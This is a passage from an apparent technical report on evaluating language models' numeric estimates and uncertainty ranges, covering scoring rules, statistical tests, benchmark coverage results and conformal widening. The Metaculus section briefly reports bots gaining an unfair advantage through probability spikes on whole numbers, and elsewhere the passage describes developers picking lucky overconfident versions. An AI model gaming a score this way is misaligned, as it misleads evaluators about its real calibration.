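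| Company employees | 1,200 | 1,050 (900–1,300) | 2,400 (2,000–2,800) | 0.37 | 10.55 |
| Dam height, meters | 80 | 92 (75–110) | 60 (50–85) | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Average | | | | 0.32 | 2.56 |

The log errors average 0.08 in size for model A's answers and 0.22 for model B's. The interval scores differ much more because two of model B's narrow ranges miss the true values.

Without logarithms, the average interval scores would be about 10,900 for model A and 124,000 for model B. The museum question would account for 99% of the difference because its answer, a count of visitors, is a larger number than the answers in meters or dollars. Cramer and colleagues left national forecasts out of their averages for the same reason.

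Bosse and colleagues explain when a log scale gives questions equal weight. Even a forecaster who states the right distribution has an expected CRPS roughly proportional to the spread of the outcomes. If the spread is a constant percentage of the quantity, taking logarithms makes the expected score the same for large and small quantities. If the variance grows in proportion to the quantity, as it does for many simple counts, taking square roots has this effect instead.

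In the European COVID-19 data, scores depended less on the size of the forecast after a log transformation than after a square-root transformation. On the original scale, when a forecast of cases two weeks ahead was ten times as high, its score was about 7.5 times as high. After a square-root transformation, scores for forecasts of 10 cases and 100,000 cases still differed by more than a factor of ten. After a log transformation, they differed by a factor of about two, and the smaller forecasts scored slightly worse.

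On the original scale, the largest penalties went to models that predicted further growth after an epidemic had peaked, whereas the log scale penalized models more for missing the start of a new wave, when numbers were still low. When Bosse and colleagues added only 0.001 to each count before taking logarithms, the smallest countries had the most influence on the average score. They suggest plotting each country's average score to see which countries affect the overall average most.

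Taking the logarithm of the scores, instead of the values before scoring, makes the rule improper. In one simulation where the correct spread was 1, forecasters scored best by stating a spread of 0.9.

### Dividing by a scale fixed in advance

In the "Uncertainty" track of the M5 competition, about 900 teams forecast nine quantiles of future Walmart sales for each of 42,840 series (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022, *The M5 uncertainty competition*). The series ranged from sales of one product in one store to Walmart's total sales in the dataset. Percentage errors wouldn't have worked, because 68% of the daily figures for single products in single stores were zero.

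Nasios and Vogklis (2023), in *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting*, describe how the organizers divided each series' pinball loss by its average day-to-day change in past data. The organizers then weighted each series by its recent sales in dollars, so mistakes on popular, expensive products counted more. *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down* (2026) weighted every series equally when it used similar data from another retailer, which had no sales weights.

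A benchmark of facts has no daily changes to divide by, but the evaluator can divide by the baseline's average score for each type of question instead. The evaluator should fix the scale and weights before anyone sees the results, since these choices determine which questions count most.

M5 also shows how much a small systematic error can matter. Nasios and Vogklis finished among the gold medalists in the separate track for point forecasts. They found afterwards that correcting a bias of about 3%, by multiplying all their forecasts by 0.97, would have put them first. They couldn't have known the right multiplier in advance.

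### Ranking models question by question

The evaluator can avoid the problem of units by ranking the models on each question and averaging the ranks. In the six-question example, each model has the better score three times, so they tie. The ranks don't reflect that model B lost by 10 points on one question and never won by more than 0.3.

Counting wins can even favor the worse model. In the earlier ticket example, making an honest 90% range half as wide worsened its expected interval score by about 50%, yet the narrower range would still score better on 63% of questions.

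At the Forecast Hub, two models also often ranked in either the top or bottom quarter, because their narrow ranges scored very well when they were close and very badly when they weren't. The Hub ensemble ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time, yet it ranked first less often than any other model. Ranks can show this kind of consistency, but the average score should determine the overall order.

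The M5 results also depended on this choice. *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (2021) describes an entry that came sixth on the official score, with 0.162 against the winner's 0.154, but third on average rank. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) rescored the top 50 teams and found that the log score favored wide forecasts, while CRPS favored narrow ones.

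### Testing the difference between two models

Both models in the example answered the same questions, so the evaluator can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and analyze the differences. This removes much of the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.8, a paired comparison needs only a fifth as many questions as an unpaired one for the same precision.

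Subtracting model A's interval scores from model B's gives −0.16, −0.17, 3.73, −0.28, 10.19 and 0.15. These differences have an average of 2.24, a standard deviation of 4.19 and a standard error of 4.19/√6 = 1.71. With six questions, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.57 standard errors on either side of the average, from −2.2 to 6.6. The interval includes zero, so six questions are not enough to say that model A is better. The same calculation for the log errors gives an average difference of 0.15, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.40.

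These intervals assume that the average difference roughly follows a bell curve, which is doubtful with six questions and one very large value. A randomization test avoids this assumption. If the models were interchangeable, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to choose the signs, and 30 of them give an average at least as far from zero as 2.24, so a gap at least this large would arise by chance 47% of the time.

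If later questions had the same average difference and spread, about 30 of them would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Weather centers use far more. AlphaGalileo's *Forecast upgrade improves wind and temperature predictions* describes a test of two ECMWF ensembles over 282 start dates, with 95% confidence intervals for the difference in CRPS.

### Questions that share a source

These tests treat every question as a separate piece of evidence. Cramer and colleagues had 556,050 predictions, but a model that missed a new wave of infections would miss it in many states and for several weeks. They warn that these correlated errors make rigorous comparisons difficult.

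A benchmark has the same problem when many questions come from one document or table. Suppose it has 30 sources with ten questions each, and score differences on questions from the same source have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average difference is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times what it would be if the questions were independent, so the 300 questions provide about as much evidence as 55 independent ones.

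The simplest remedy is to average the differences within each source and run the test on the 30 averages. An evaluator can also repeatedly draw whole sources at random, with replacement, recompute the difference, and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Neither method is reliable with a handful of sources.

### Whether error scores need fewer questions

Error scores use more information than right-or-wrong grades, so they should need fewer questions to tell models apart. There are few direct measurements of this for language models, but a calculation shows that the advantage depends on how many extreme errors the models make.

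Suppose two unbiased models have log errors that follow bell curves, with a spread of 0.10 for one and 0.12 for the other. The table shows how many questions per model an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, without pairing. In the last column, both models also give an answer 1,000 times too high on 3% of questions.

| Measure | No extreme errors | 3% extreme errors |
|---|---|---|
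| Right or wrong, 5% band | 1,000 | 1,040 |
| Size of the log error | 270 | 89,000 |
| WorldBench error, which can't exceed 1 | 280 | 2,400 |

Without extreme errors, telling the models apart takes about a quarter as many questions with the log error as with the 5% band. With extreme errors, it takes more than 80 times as many, because a few huge values obscure the small difference between the models. Even the capped measure does worse than right-or-wrong grading.

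The evaluator can keep most of the advantage by reporting both the share of answers off by more than a factor of ten and the average log error of the rest. The evaluator shouldn't rank models by that average alone, since a model could improve it by turning moderate errors into extreme ones.

### When only first place counts

Proper scoring rules reward honesty when forecasters want the best expected score. Someone who only wants to finish first may do better by misreporting.

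*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and another thinks 90%. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she considers 20% likely. If she exaggerates and reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which raises her chance of winning to 80%.

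Competitors in forecasting contests do choose entries for their chance of winning. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games said he had modeled the other entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize.

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a larger number of events doesn't always solve the problem, although many people expected it to. A forecaster who is far ahead can gain by being too cautious, just as those who are behind gain by exaggerating. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that one side of each of 32 events has a 90% chance, and all the rivals report 50% every time. If the forecaster reports 90%, they beat the rivals as long as no more than nine events go the other way. If they report 70%, they still win with up to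 12.

The gain in this example is tiny, because ten or more such surprises would happen less than once in 1,000 contests, but the reports are 20 percentage points away from what the forecaster believes. However, Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants report roughly what they believe if each is unsure enough about the other's forecasts and the outcomes.

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no competition with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty the strictly best strategy. They instead hold a lottery for each event, in which each forecaster's chance of winning depends on how their score compares with the others' average. The prize goes to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100%.

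A benchmark doesn't need a lottery, though one makes sense for awarding a single prize. A language model usually has no information about the competing models, so the incentive acts on its developer, who can choose the prompt, the width of the ranges and which version to submit. A developer who tries 20 versions and publishes the one with the best score will tend to pick a lucky, overconfident one. Evaluators can reduce this by limiting submissions, keeping the questions secret, and publishing average scores with confidence intervals instead of naming a winner whenever one model is slightly ahead.

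### Weighting models by their record

An evaluator may want to combine several models' ranges instead of choosing one model. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on risk analysis, developed a way to do this with human experts and described it in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. The experts first answer calibration questions whose answers the organizer already knows. Their responses determine how much weight each expert gets on the questions nobody can answer yet.

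Each expert states a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every question. The true values should fall into the four groups these create 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If *s* is the observed share in a group, *p* is the expected share and *N* is the number of questions, the measure of miscalibration is

2*N* × sum over the groups of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly as the scored expert by chance. The method also gives an information score, which is higher when an expert's distributions are narrow relative to a broad background range. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a chosen threshold.

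Suppose two language models answer ten calibration questions.

| | True values in the four groups | Calibration score | Information score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5, 4.5, 4.5, 0.5 | | | |
| Model C | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Model D | 4, 2, 1, 3 | 0.0001 | 2.4 | 0.0002 |

Model D's distributions are much narrower, but seven of its ten 90% ranges miss the true value. Model C gets more than 2,000 times as much weight, so the combined forecast is almost identical to Model C's.

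Cooke's weights are less suitable as a benchmark score, and the interval score is better for comparing models. Under Cooke's weights, a range that misses by 1% counts the same as one that misses by a factor of ten. The calibration score also depends on the number of questions. If model C had the same shares over 40 questions instead of ten, its calibration score would fall from 0.68 to 0.11, because the same deviation is less likely to be due to chance over more questions. Models therefore have to answer the same number of questions for their calibration scores to be comparable.

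### How fact questions differ from a forecast series

A weather center predicts the same quantities at the same places every day, so its past scores are a good guide to future ones. A benchmark contains only the questions its designers chose, and users ask different ones. A confidence interval shows how much the result might change with more questions chosen in the same way, but it doesn't account for this difference. The evaluator should therefore report scores by topic, so readers can look at the topics that matter to them.

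Forecasters also must not have seen the answers, but the Forecast Hub had to allow for late submissions. Teams submitted or updated 230 of the 3,555 files more than 24 hours after the deadline, and the Hub took their word that they were correcting mistakes and had used only data available earlier.

This problem is much larger for language models, because any published fact may be in the training data. Mixing memorized answers with unfamiliar ones can hide overconfidence, just as mixing settled facts with forecasts can. Memorized answers would distort Cooke's weights even more, since a model could get a high weight from well-known calibration questions and then dominate the forecast for a quantity its training data barely covers.

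An evaluator can reduce the problem by using figures published after the models' training ended and switching off web search. If the benchmark must include older facts, the evaluator can group questions by how widely known each figure is and compare the models within each group.

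## How often models' stated ranges contain the truth

In nearly every published test, language models' stated ranges contain the true value less often than they should. The rates vary from 79% for the best model in a test of 90% ranges to an average of 16% in a study of algorithm performance. Much of this variation comes from the questions and prompts, so a model's rate in one study is a poor predictor of its rate in another.

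### Forecasts of numbers in the news

Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions about business, politics, transport and other subjects. A program wrote the questions from news articles. The answers came out between September 2025 and January 2026, after the training cutoffs that developers give for all 11 models. In the main test, models could search a collection of about 320,000 news articles before answering. The table shows coverage for some of the models.

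| Model | Coverage of 90% ranges |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

With 1,000 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 could easily be due to chance, but all the models are clearly below 90%.

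Coverage and the interval score sometimes rank models differently. GPT-5.4 had higher coverage than Claude Opus 4.6, but its average interval score on a log scale was worse, 7.32 against 7.00 (lower is better). GPT-5.1 also had a clearly better interval score than GPT-5.4, despite slightly lower coverage. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ranges were fairly wide and still missed about a third of the answers.

A score of 7 is very poor. A forecaster with perfectly calibrated ranges would get about the same score if each range ran from one eighteenth of the median to 18 times the median. The models' ranges were probably much narrower, so most of the score must come from penalties for distant misses. If the upper bound of GPT-5.4's average range was three times the lower bound, its misses were off by a factor of about 3.5 on average.

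A few enormous misses could produce the same average. A range that is a thousand times too low because of a unit mistake adds about 138 points to the score for that question. If 5% of a model's ranges had this mistake, they would add about 7 points to its average score, as much as GPT-5.4's whole score. A median score would help show whether ordinary misses or a few extreme ones raised the average.

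### Reasoning, searching and the requested confidence

Qin and Andriushchenko also varied how long four models reasoned. In this test the models got a short background text and couldn't search. Each cell gives the coverage of the 90% ranges, with the average log interval score in brackets.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% (7.43) | 78.4% (6.97) | 76.0% (7.42) |
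| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% (7.45) | 69.7% (7.05) | 72.6% (6.74) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% (8.35) | 71.4% (8.12) | 72.7% (7.80) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% (8.62) | not available | 65.0% (8.29) |

More reasoning clearly helped Claude Opus 4.5, helped two other models a little and made no consistent difference to GPT-5.1. Claude Opus 4.5 at high effort had the best score in the table, although GPT-5.1 at medium effort had almost six points more coverage.

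Search helped the weaker open models most. Qin and Andriushchenko describe smaller gains for the leading models, and two of them had lower coverage with search. GPT-5.1's coverage was 74.6% with search and at least 76.0% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 68.0% with search and at least 69.9% without it. Reading articles may have increased these models' confidence more than their accuracy.

The models seem to have some idea of which questions are hard. Coverage was about 86% on questions where a model stopped after one round of searching and 65% where it went through five, probably because the models searched longer on hard questions but didn't widen their ranges enough. Qin and Andriushchenko also found that ranges were wider when their midpoints were further from the truth. This is weaker evidence, because they divided both the width and the error by the true value, so an unexpectedly small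 true value makes both look large whatever the model knew.

When the prompt didn't mention a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%. These lower figures don't show worse calibration, because a range given without a stated level may be a 70% range rather than a 90% one. When the prompt did give a level, three models' ranges contained the truth less often than requested at 80%, 90% and 95%, and the gap grew as the level rose.

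### Why coverage falls for large quantities

When the true answer was between 1 and 10, most models' ranges contained it more than 80% of the time. When the answer was above 100,000, most models' ranges contained it less than 65% of the time, and several models' ranges did so less than 50% of the time. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble judging scale.

That may be right, but other things could also contribute. Large quantities often come in thousands, millions or billions, so a model has more chances to get the unit wrong. Small whole numbers also tend to raise coverage, as in Brehmer and Gneiting's example of a count from 0 to 3.

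Third, they grouped the questions by their true answers. Suppose a forecaster gives the same well-calibrated 90% range, 10,000 to 200,000, for 100 similar quantities. About five will be above 200,000, and an evaluator who looks only at quantities above 200,000 will find zero coverage. Grouping questions by the model's median estimate avoids this, because the forecaster knew that number when choosing the range.

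### Questions with answers that were already public

Qin and Andriushchenko tried to remove questions that a model could answer by recalling a fact, but some remain. One of their three published examples asks how much climate finance developed countries had agreed to provide each year by 2035. Governments agreed on the figure, 300 billion dollars, at a UN summit in November 2024, ten months before the question period began, so a model could have learned it in training.

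Another example is the number of deaths confirmed by October 2025 in the crash of Air India Flight 171. The plane crashed in June, so articles from that summer would already have given a figure close to the final count. The remaining example is the 2025 silver deficit, the amount by which demand exceeds supply. Nobody could have measured the whole year's deficit by the time most of these questions were settled, so the answer key's figure of 117.6 million ounces is probably a projection. A model that predicted the real deficit perfectly could still miss that figure.

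Three examples are too few to tell how common such questions are. If they are common, coverage on the real forecasts is probably lower than the published figures. For example, if a fifth of the questions were lookups and Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained the answer to 95% of those, its coverage on the rest would be about 75%, compared with the published 79% for all questions.

### Statistics that models are unlikely to have memorized

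In OpenEstimate, Renda and colleagues computed 178 averages from three datasets: Glassdoor job listings, PitchBook company records, and the US health survey NHANES. For most, they first filtered the data by up to three randomly chosen conditions. For example, a model might have to estimate the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Somebody who knows about health could estimate this, but probably nobody has published the exact figure. Nineteen of the averages cover a whole dataset, and models are more likely to have seen those.

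The models stated a full distribution for each average. A simple statistical baseline estimated the same average from five random records in the relevant group, such as five patients. The table divides each model's CRPS by the baseline's, so a value above 1 means the model did worse than the baseline.

| Model | Job listings | Companies | Health survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.42 | 1.01 | 1.17 |
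| o3-mini | 3.17 | 0.99 | 1.35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.50 | 1.04 | 1.65 |
| GPT-4o | 3.31 | 1.10 | 1.86 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.56 | 1.13 | 2.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.56 | 2.74 | 19.17 |

Only o3-mini beat the baseline anywhere, and only by 1%. The last row mostly reflects the smallest model's trouble with units.

The baseline is harder to beat in some columns than in others, so the differences between columns don't show that models are more accurate about companies than about jobs. If salaries in a group vary by about 30%, an average of five has a standard error of 13%. If company funding varies by 300%, the standard error is 134%. A model that was typically 20% off on both would lose to the baseline on salaries and easily beat it on funding.

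Units also affect the ratios. The formula averages the raw scores across a dataset before dividing, so statistics with large values count most.

Renda and colleagues also counted how often o4-mini's estimate was closer to the truth than the baseline's.

| Records the baseline sees | Job listings | Companies | Health survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 51% | 74% |
| 10 | 22% | 51% | 60% |
| 20 | 13% | 49% | 47% |
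| 30 | 9% | 51% | 38% |

On the health survey, o4-mini was closer than the five-record baseline on 74% of the statistics, but its average CRPS was 17% worse. A few large errors, overly narrow distributions, or both could explain the worse average. The figures in the company column hardly change as the baseline uses more records. Average funding depends heavily on a few very large companies, which a sample of 30 will often miss.

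The models' estimates were still useful as a starting point. When the researchers combined o4-mini's distribution with five records, the result was closer to the truth than an estimate from the records alone about 70% of the time in all three datasets.

### What CRPS can't show about calibration

CRPS, which Renda and colleagues present as their measure of calibration, also depends on accuracy. Two forecasters whose beliefs are perfectly calibrated bell curves, one with a spread of 10 and the other with a spread of 20, would have expected scores of 5.6 and 11.3. The second score is twice the first, although neither forecaster has any calibration error. A ratio of 2.42 on job listings could therefore come from well-calibrated uncertainty, overconfidence or both.

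Their other results are more direct evidence. For company statistics, even the best models' distributions included 80% of the true values only within three standard deviations either side of the mean. If the distributions were calibrated bell curves, 1.28 would be enough, so they were less than half as wide as they should have been. For job listings, the models' distributions were if anything too wide.

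The models also tended to guess too high. For every model in all three datasets, more than a quarter of the true values fell in the lowest quarter of its distributions.

Renda and colleagues asked GPT-4o and o4-mini for the parameters of a distribution, five quantiles, or a mean and a standard deviation. They also varied the general instructions and the temperature or reasoning effort. They concluded that none of these settings had a consequential effect, a more pessimistic view than that of Hobor and colleagues, who described modest improvements.

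### Predicting how well algorithms perform

Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026) report the lowest coverage, in *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*. They asked eight models to predict how well four algorithms would do on 13 datasets. The algorithms try to work out from data which variables influence which others. For each algorithm and dataset, each model gave ranges for four measures of performance, making 208 ranges per model. The researchers used the average of 100 real runs as the correct answer.

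On average, the models' ranges contained the key 15.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 39.4%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 15.4%. Ranges chosen at random contained the key 36.5% of the time, so seven of the eight models did worse than chance.

These figures are hard to interpret as calibration because the researchers averaged each model's answers to three prompts, and only one specified a confidence level. It asked for ranges that would capture 95% of typical outcomes over repeated runs, while the other two asked for "performance ranges". We therefore can't know what coverage the averaged range should have had. The frequent misses still matter, since a range of typical outcomes should usually include the average one.

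The random ranges did well because they were wide. The range between two random points from 0 to 1 covers a third of the scale on average, and half the time it contains a value at the middle of the scale. An interval score also takes width into account, so it would be a fairer test of which ranges were more useful.

Venkatesh and colleagues add that the models' ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the confidence intervals from the real runs. But those intervals describe how precisely 100 runs determine an average, so they narrow as the number of runs grows. With 10,000 runs they would be one-tenth as wide, and the same model ranges would be 80 to 270 times as wide as the intervals.

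The researchers attribute Claude Opus 4.6's lead to memorized results for well-known datasets. This is doubtful, because the model's ranges contained the truth more often on four datasets the researchers had generated themselves (47%) than on the nine well-known ones (36%). The other seven models did do better on the well-known datasets, as they would if they had memorized results.

### Confidence without stated ranges

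Some studies of numeric forecasts have no coverage figures. For example, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) collected 2,256 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus for *Introducing FORECAST*, and 349 of them ask for a quantity. Their published results use only 20 to 81 of the quantity questions per model, and the models, which range from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, are far behind current ones.

The models in this study gave a single number. The researchers took each model's confidence from the probabilities of the text it wrote and used it to set the width of a bell curve, within two fixed limits. They then used a form of CRPS to compare this curve with a second one, centered on the correct answer, whose width came from the final forecasts of Metaculus users. Those users forecast just before the question was settled, when they often knew much more than the model could have.

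On the questions that all the models answered, this CRPS differed from the score for absolute error by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it added little information about uncertainty. Oddly, Pythia-160m, a tiny model, tied for the lowest percentage error, possibly because it guessed low, which keeps percentage error down. Yuan and colleagues also asked models to state their confidence in words, but most models couldn't do it consistently.

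### A newer model analyzing data

Most of these results are for models released before mid-2026, but *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that analyze data, includes GPT-6 Astra. Agents estimate the effect of one variable on another and give a 95% range. GPT-6 Astra's ranges contained the true effect 46% of the time. One version of the test has only 7 questions about average effects and another has 34, but the gap between 46% and 95% is too large to be explained by the small number of questions.

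This task differs from recalling or forecasting a number because the agent has the data. Standard software computes a 95% range for an effect, but the range accounts only for chance variation in the data. If the agent adjusts for the wrong variables, the range can be narrow and in the wrong place. *CausalDS* describes GPT-6 Astra's ranges as only somewhat too tight. GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 26B had the lowest coverage. For one kind of miss, their ranges would typically have had to be six to eight times as wide to reach the truth.

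### Numeric questions in forecasting tournaments

Tournaments also test models against people. Metaculus runs contests for bots, which are programs that use language models to research questions and submit forecasts. It added numeric questions in early 2025. Wilson and Bash explain that bots have to submit a full distribution on these questions. A typical one asked for the average US price of gasoline in April 2026, which turned out to be $4.103 a gallon.

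Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten of the site's most successful human forecasters, called Pros. The score is based on the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a positive score means the bots did better.

| Question type | April to June 2025 | January to April 2026 |
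|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.5 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.0 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.5 |
| All questions | −20.0 | −1.3 |

The bots went from well behind the Pros to slightly ahead on numeric questions in less than a year. But each numeric figure comes from only 21 questions, and Metaculus warns against putting much weight on the breakdown. The evidence that the bots improved overall is stronger. The Pros' overall lead was much too large to be chance in 2025, but it wasn't statistically significant in 2026. On ForecastBench, which asks yes-or-no questions, several models are statistically tied with the best human forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

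On numeric questions, Metaculus rejects distributions that put almost no probability within the question's permitted limits, so bots escape the penalty for their worst forecasts. The site's interface also stops people from making such forecasts. Some bots gained an unfair advantage by putting tall spikes of probability on whole numbers, the same trick earlier forecasters used against the log score. When Metaculus discovers this, it now converts the question to a list of separate outcomes.

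The tournament results also don't show how a single model would do when asked once, because the bot team's forecast was the average of up to ten distributions. Such an average is usually wider than the individual distributions, which helps if the individual bots are overconfident. Over all question types, the best bot on its own scored −4.5 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The score can't show whether either team was calibrated, because it only compares the two, and two equally overconfident teams would tie.

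### Why coverage differs so much between studies

Part of the difference comes from the confidence level that evaluators ask for. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, models' 99% ranges for rough estimates contained the truth 65% of the time, while DeepSeek v3.2's 90% ranges for news forecasts contained it 61.5% of the time. These rates aren't directly comparable because the stated confidence levels differ. One way to compare them is to calculate how many times wider the ranges would have to be to reach their stated level if errors followed a bell curve.

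| Ranges | Stated level | Coverage | Times too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| News forecasts, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 79.1% | 1.3 |
| News forecasts, DeepSeek v3.2 | 90% | 61.5% | 1.9 |
| Company statistics, best models | 99.7% (three standard deviations) | about 80% | 2.3 |
| Rough estimates, average of several models | 99% | 65% | 2.8 |
| Effects estimated from data, GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 46% | 3.2 |

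The ranges for rough estimates are further from the right width than DeepSeek v3.2's, despite their higher coverage. The last column is approximate because real errors include more extreme values than a bell curve does. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to reconcile with the description of its ranges as only somewhat too tight, so many of its misses probably have another cause, such as a wrong choice of method. The algorithm study isn't in the table because its ranges had no single stated confidence level.

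Some models appear in more than one study, which helps to separate the effect of the model from that of the questions. Claude Opus 4.6's ranges contained the truth 73.6% of the time on news forecasts and 39.4% of the time on algorithm performance. For versions of DeepSeek v3.2, the figures were 61.5% and 14.9%. For Gemini 3 Pro, they were about 64% on news questions without search and 13.0% on algorithms. Because the models were the same or nearly the same, differences this large must come mostly from the questions, the prompts and the information available.

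Harder questions lower a model's coverage unless it widens its ranges to match. Suppose a model's ranges extend 20% either side of its estimate, and its errors follow a bell curve. Its coverage will be 90% on questions where the errors have a standard deviation of 12%, 60% where it is 24%, and 32% where it is 48%. An evaluator could get any of these results from the same model by choosing different questions.

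The wording of the question also matters, because a range can describe different things. Renda and colleagues told models to state their uncertainty about a group's average, not how much individuals in the group vary. One prompt in the algorithm study asked how much individual runs would vary, but the answer key was the average over all the runs. A model can be right about how much runs vary and still be badly wrong about their average, and a single range can't separate the two.

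Even within the news forecasts, where every model got the same prompt, a typical model's coverage fell by more than 15 percentage points from questions with the smallest whole-number answers to those with the largest, compared with a gap of about 18 points between the best and worst of the 11 models. A benchmark with more questions about budgets and fewer about small counts could therefore lower every model's coverage by several points.

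## Correcting ranges that are too narrow

If a model's past ranges were too narrow, an evaluator can measure by how much and widen the next ones to match. Conformal prediction does this without access to the model's internals. Developers can also train models to give better numbers and ranges, though some training methods make the stated uncertainty worse.

### Widening ranges by past misses

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs a set of calibration questions with known answers. Suppose a model gives 80% ranges for the price of a hotel room in nine cities. In the last column, a negative number means the true price was inside the range and shows how far it was from the nearest bound.

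| City | 80% range | True price | Distance outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 to $110 | $104 | −6 |
| 2 | $120 to $140 | $151 | 11 |
| 3 | $60 to $75 | $72 | −3 |
| 4 | $200 to $230 | $188 | 12 |
| 5 | $80 to $95 | $99 | 4 |
| 6 | $150 to $170 | $163 | −7 |
| 7 | $100 to $115 | $137 | 22 |
| 8 | $70 to $90 | $85 | −5 |
| 9 | $130 to $150 | $157 | 7 |

Only four of the nine ranges contain the true price. The evaluator corrects future ranges as follows.

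1. Sort the distances: −7, −6, −5, −3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 22.
2. Multiply the confidence level by the number of questions plus one, and round up. Here that is 0.8 × 10 = 8.
3. Take the eighth smallest distance, $12.
4. Widen every new range by $12 at each end, so $100 to $120 becomes $88 to $132.

If the model's ranges were too wide, the chosen distance would be negative and the same steps would narrow them.

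This works because a tenth city that resembles the other nine is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the sorted list. So there is an 80% chance that its distance is no larger than the eighth smallest of the other nine, in which case the widened range contains the true price. The argument doesn't assume that the distances follow a bell curve or that the model predicts hotel prices well.

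A 90% range needs at least 9 calibration questions, a 95% range at least 19, and a 99% range at least 99. With fewer, only an infinitely wide range would have the guarantee.

### What the guarantee doesn't cover

The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets an evaluator might have drawn. With only nine questions, the true coverage of the widened ranges would typically differ from 80% by about 12 percentage points. With 500 questions and 90% ranges, it would typically be within about 1.3 points of 90%.

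It is also an average over topics. Suppose half the questions are about European cities, where the model's errors have a spread of $5, and half are about other cities, where the spread is $20. If the model gives ranges of the same width everywhere, a correction that produces 80% coverage overall will produce nearly 100% for European cities and 60% for the others. An evaluator who needs the right coverage for each topic has to calibrate the topics separately, with enough questions in each.

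New questions also have to resemble the ones used to set the correction. A correction based on questions about familiar facts will leave the ranges too narrow for forecasts with larger errors.

### Order-of-magnitude questions

*LLMs are Overconfident* tested this correction on FermiEval, a set of 1,000 estimation questions from Science Olympiad contests. One question is how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answer key gives only the nearest power of ten, here 10^13, and the models had to give whole powers of ten as their bounds. The paper used half the questions for calibration and the other half for testing.

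In the main test, three small, cheap models gave ranges at several confidence levels. Their 99% ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time on average. Asking for higher confidence made little difference to this rate. GPT-4o mini's 90% ranges contained the answer 63% of the time, its 95% ranges 59% and its 99% ranges 64%.

The table shows average interval scores before and after the conformal correction, measured in powers of ten. Lower is better.

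| Stated level | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Grok 4 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27.9 → 20.8 | 31.0 → 21.6 | 28.9 → 23.3 |
| 95% | 55.6 → 42.7 | 63.7 → 43.6 | 59.3 → 42.6 |
| 99% | 237.6 → 109.0 | 321.9 → 122.2 | 318.6 → 125.3 |

GPT-4o mini's score of 237.6 implies some very large misses. At the 99% level, each power of ten between the range and the true answer adds 200 points. If the average range spanned three powers of ten, penalties made up the other 234.6 points, which is an average of 1.17 powers of ten per question. Only 36% of the ranges missed, so those ranges missed by an average of 3.3 powers of ten, a factor of nearly 2,000. Assuming an average width of ten powers of ten instead of three would lower the average miss only to 3.2.

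The typical miss may have been smaller than this, because a few very large misses can raise the average a lot. The true answers range from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰, and a single miss by 50 powers of ten would add 20 points to the average over 500 questions. Six of those would account for half the score. If every miss had been by one power of ten, the smallest possible, the penalties would have averaged only 72.

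After the correction, coverage was close to 99%, but the ranges must have been too wide to be very useful. When coverage equals the stated level, the average interval score is the average width plus twice the average distance of the misses. If the remaining misses fell an average of 20 powers of ten outside their ranges, a score of 109 means the average range spanned 69 powers of ten. With 500 calibration questions, the fifth-largest miss determines how much to widen every 99% range, even for easy questions. Evaluators who want informative ranges should ask for a lower level, such as 90%.

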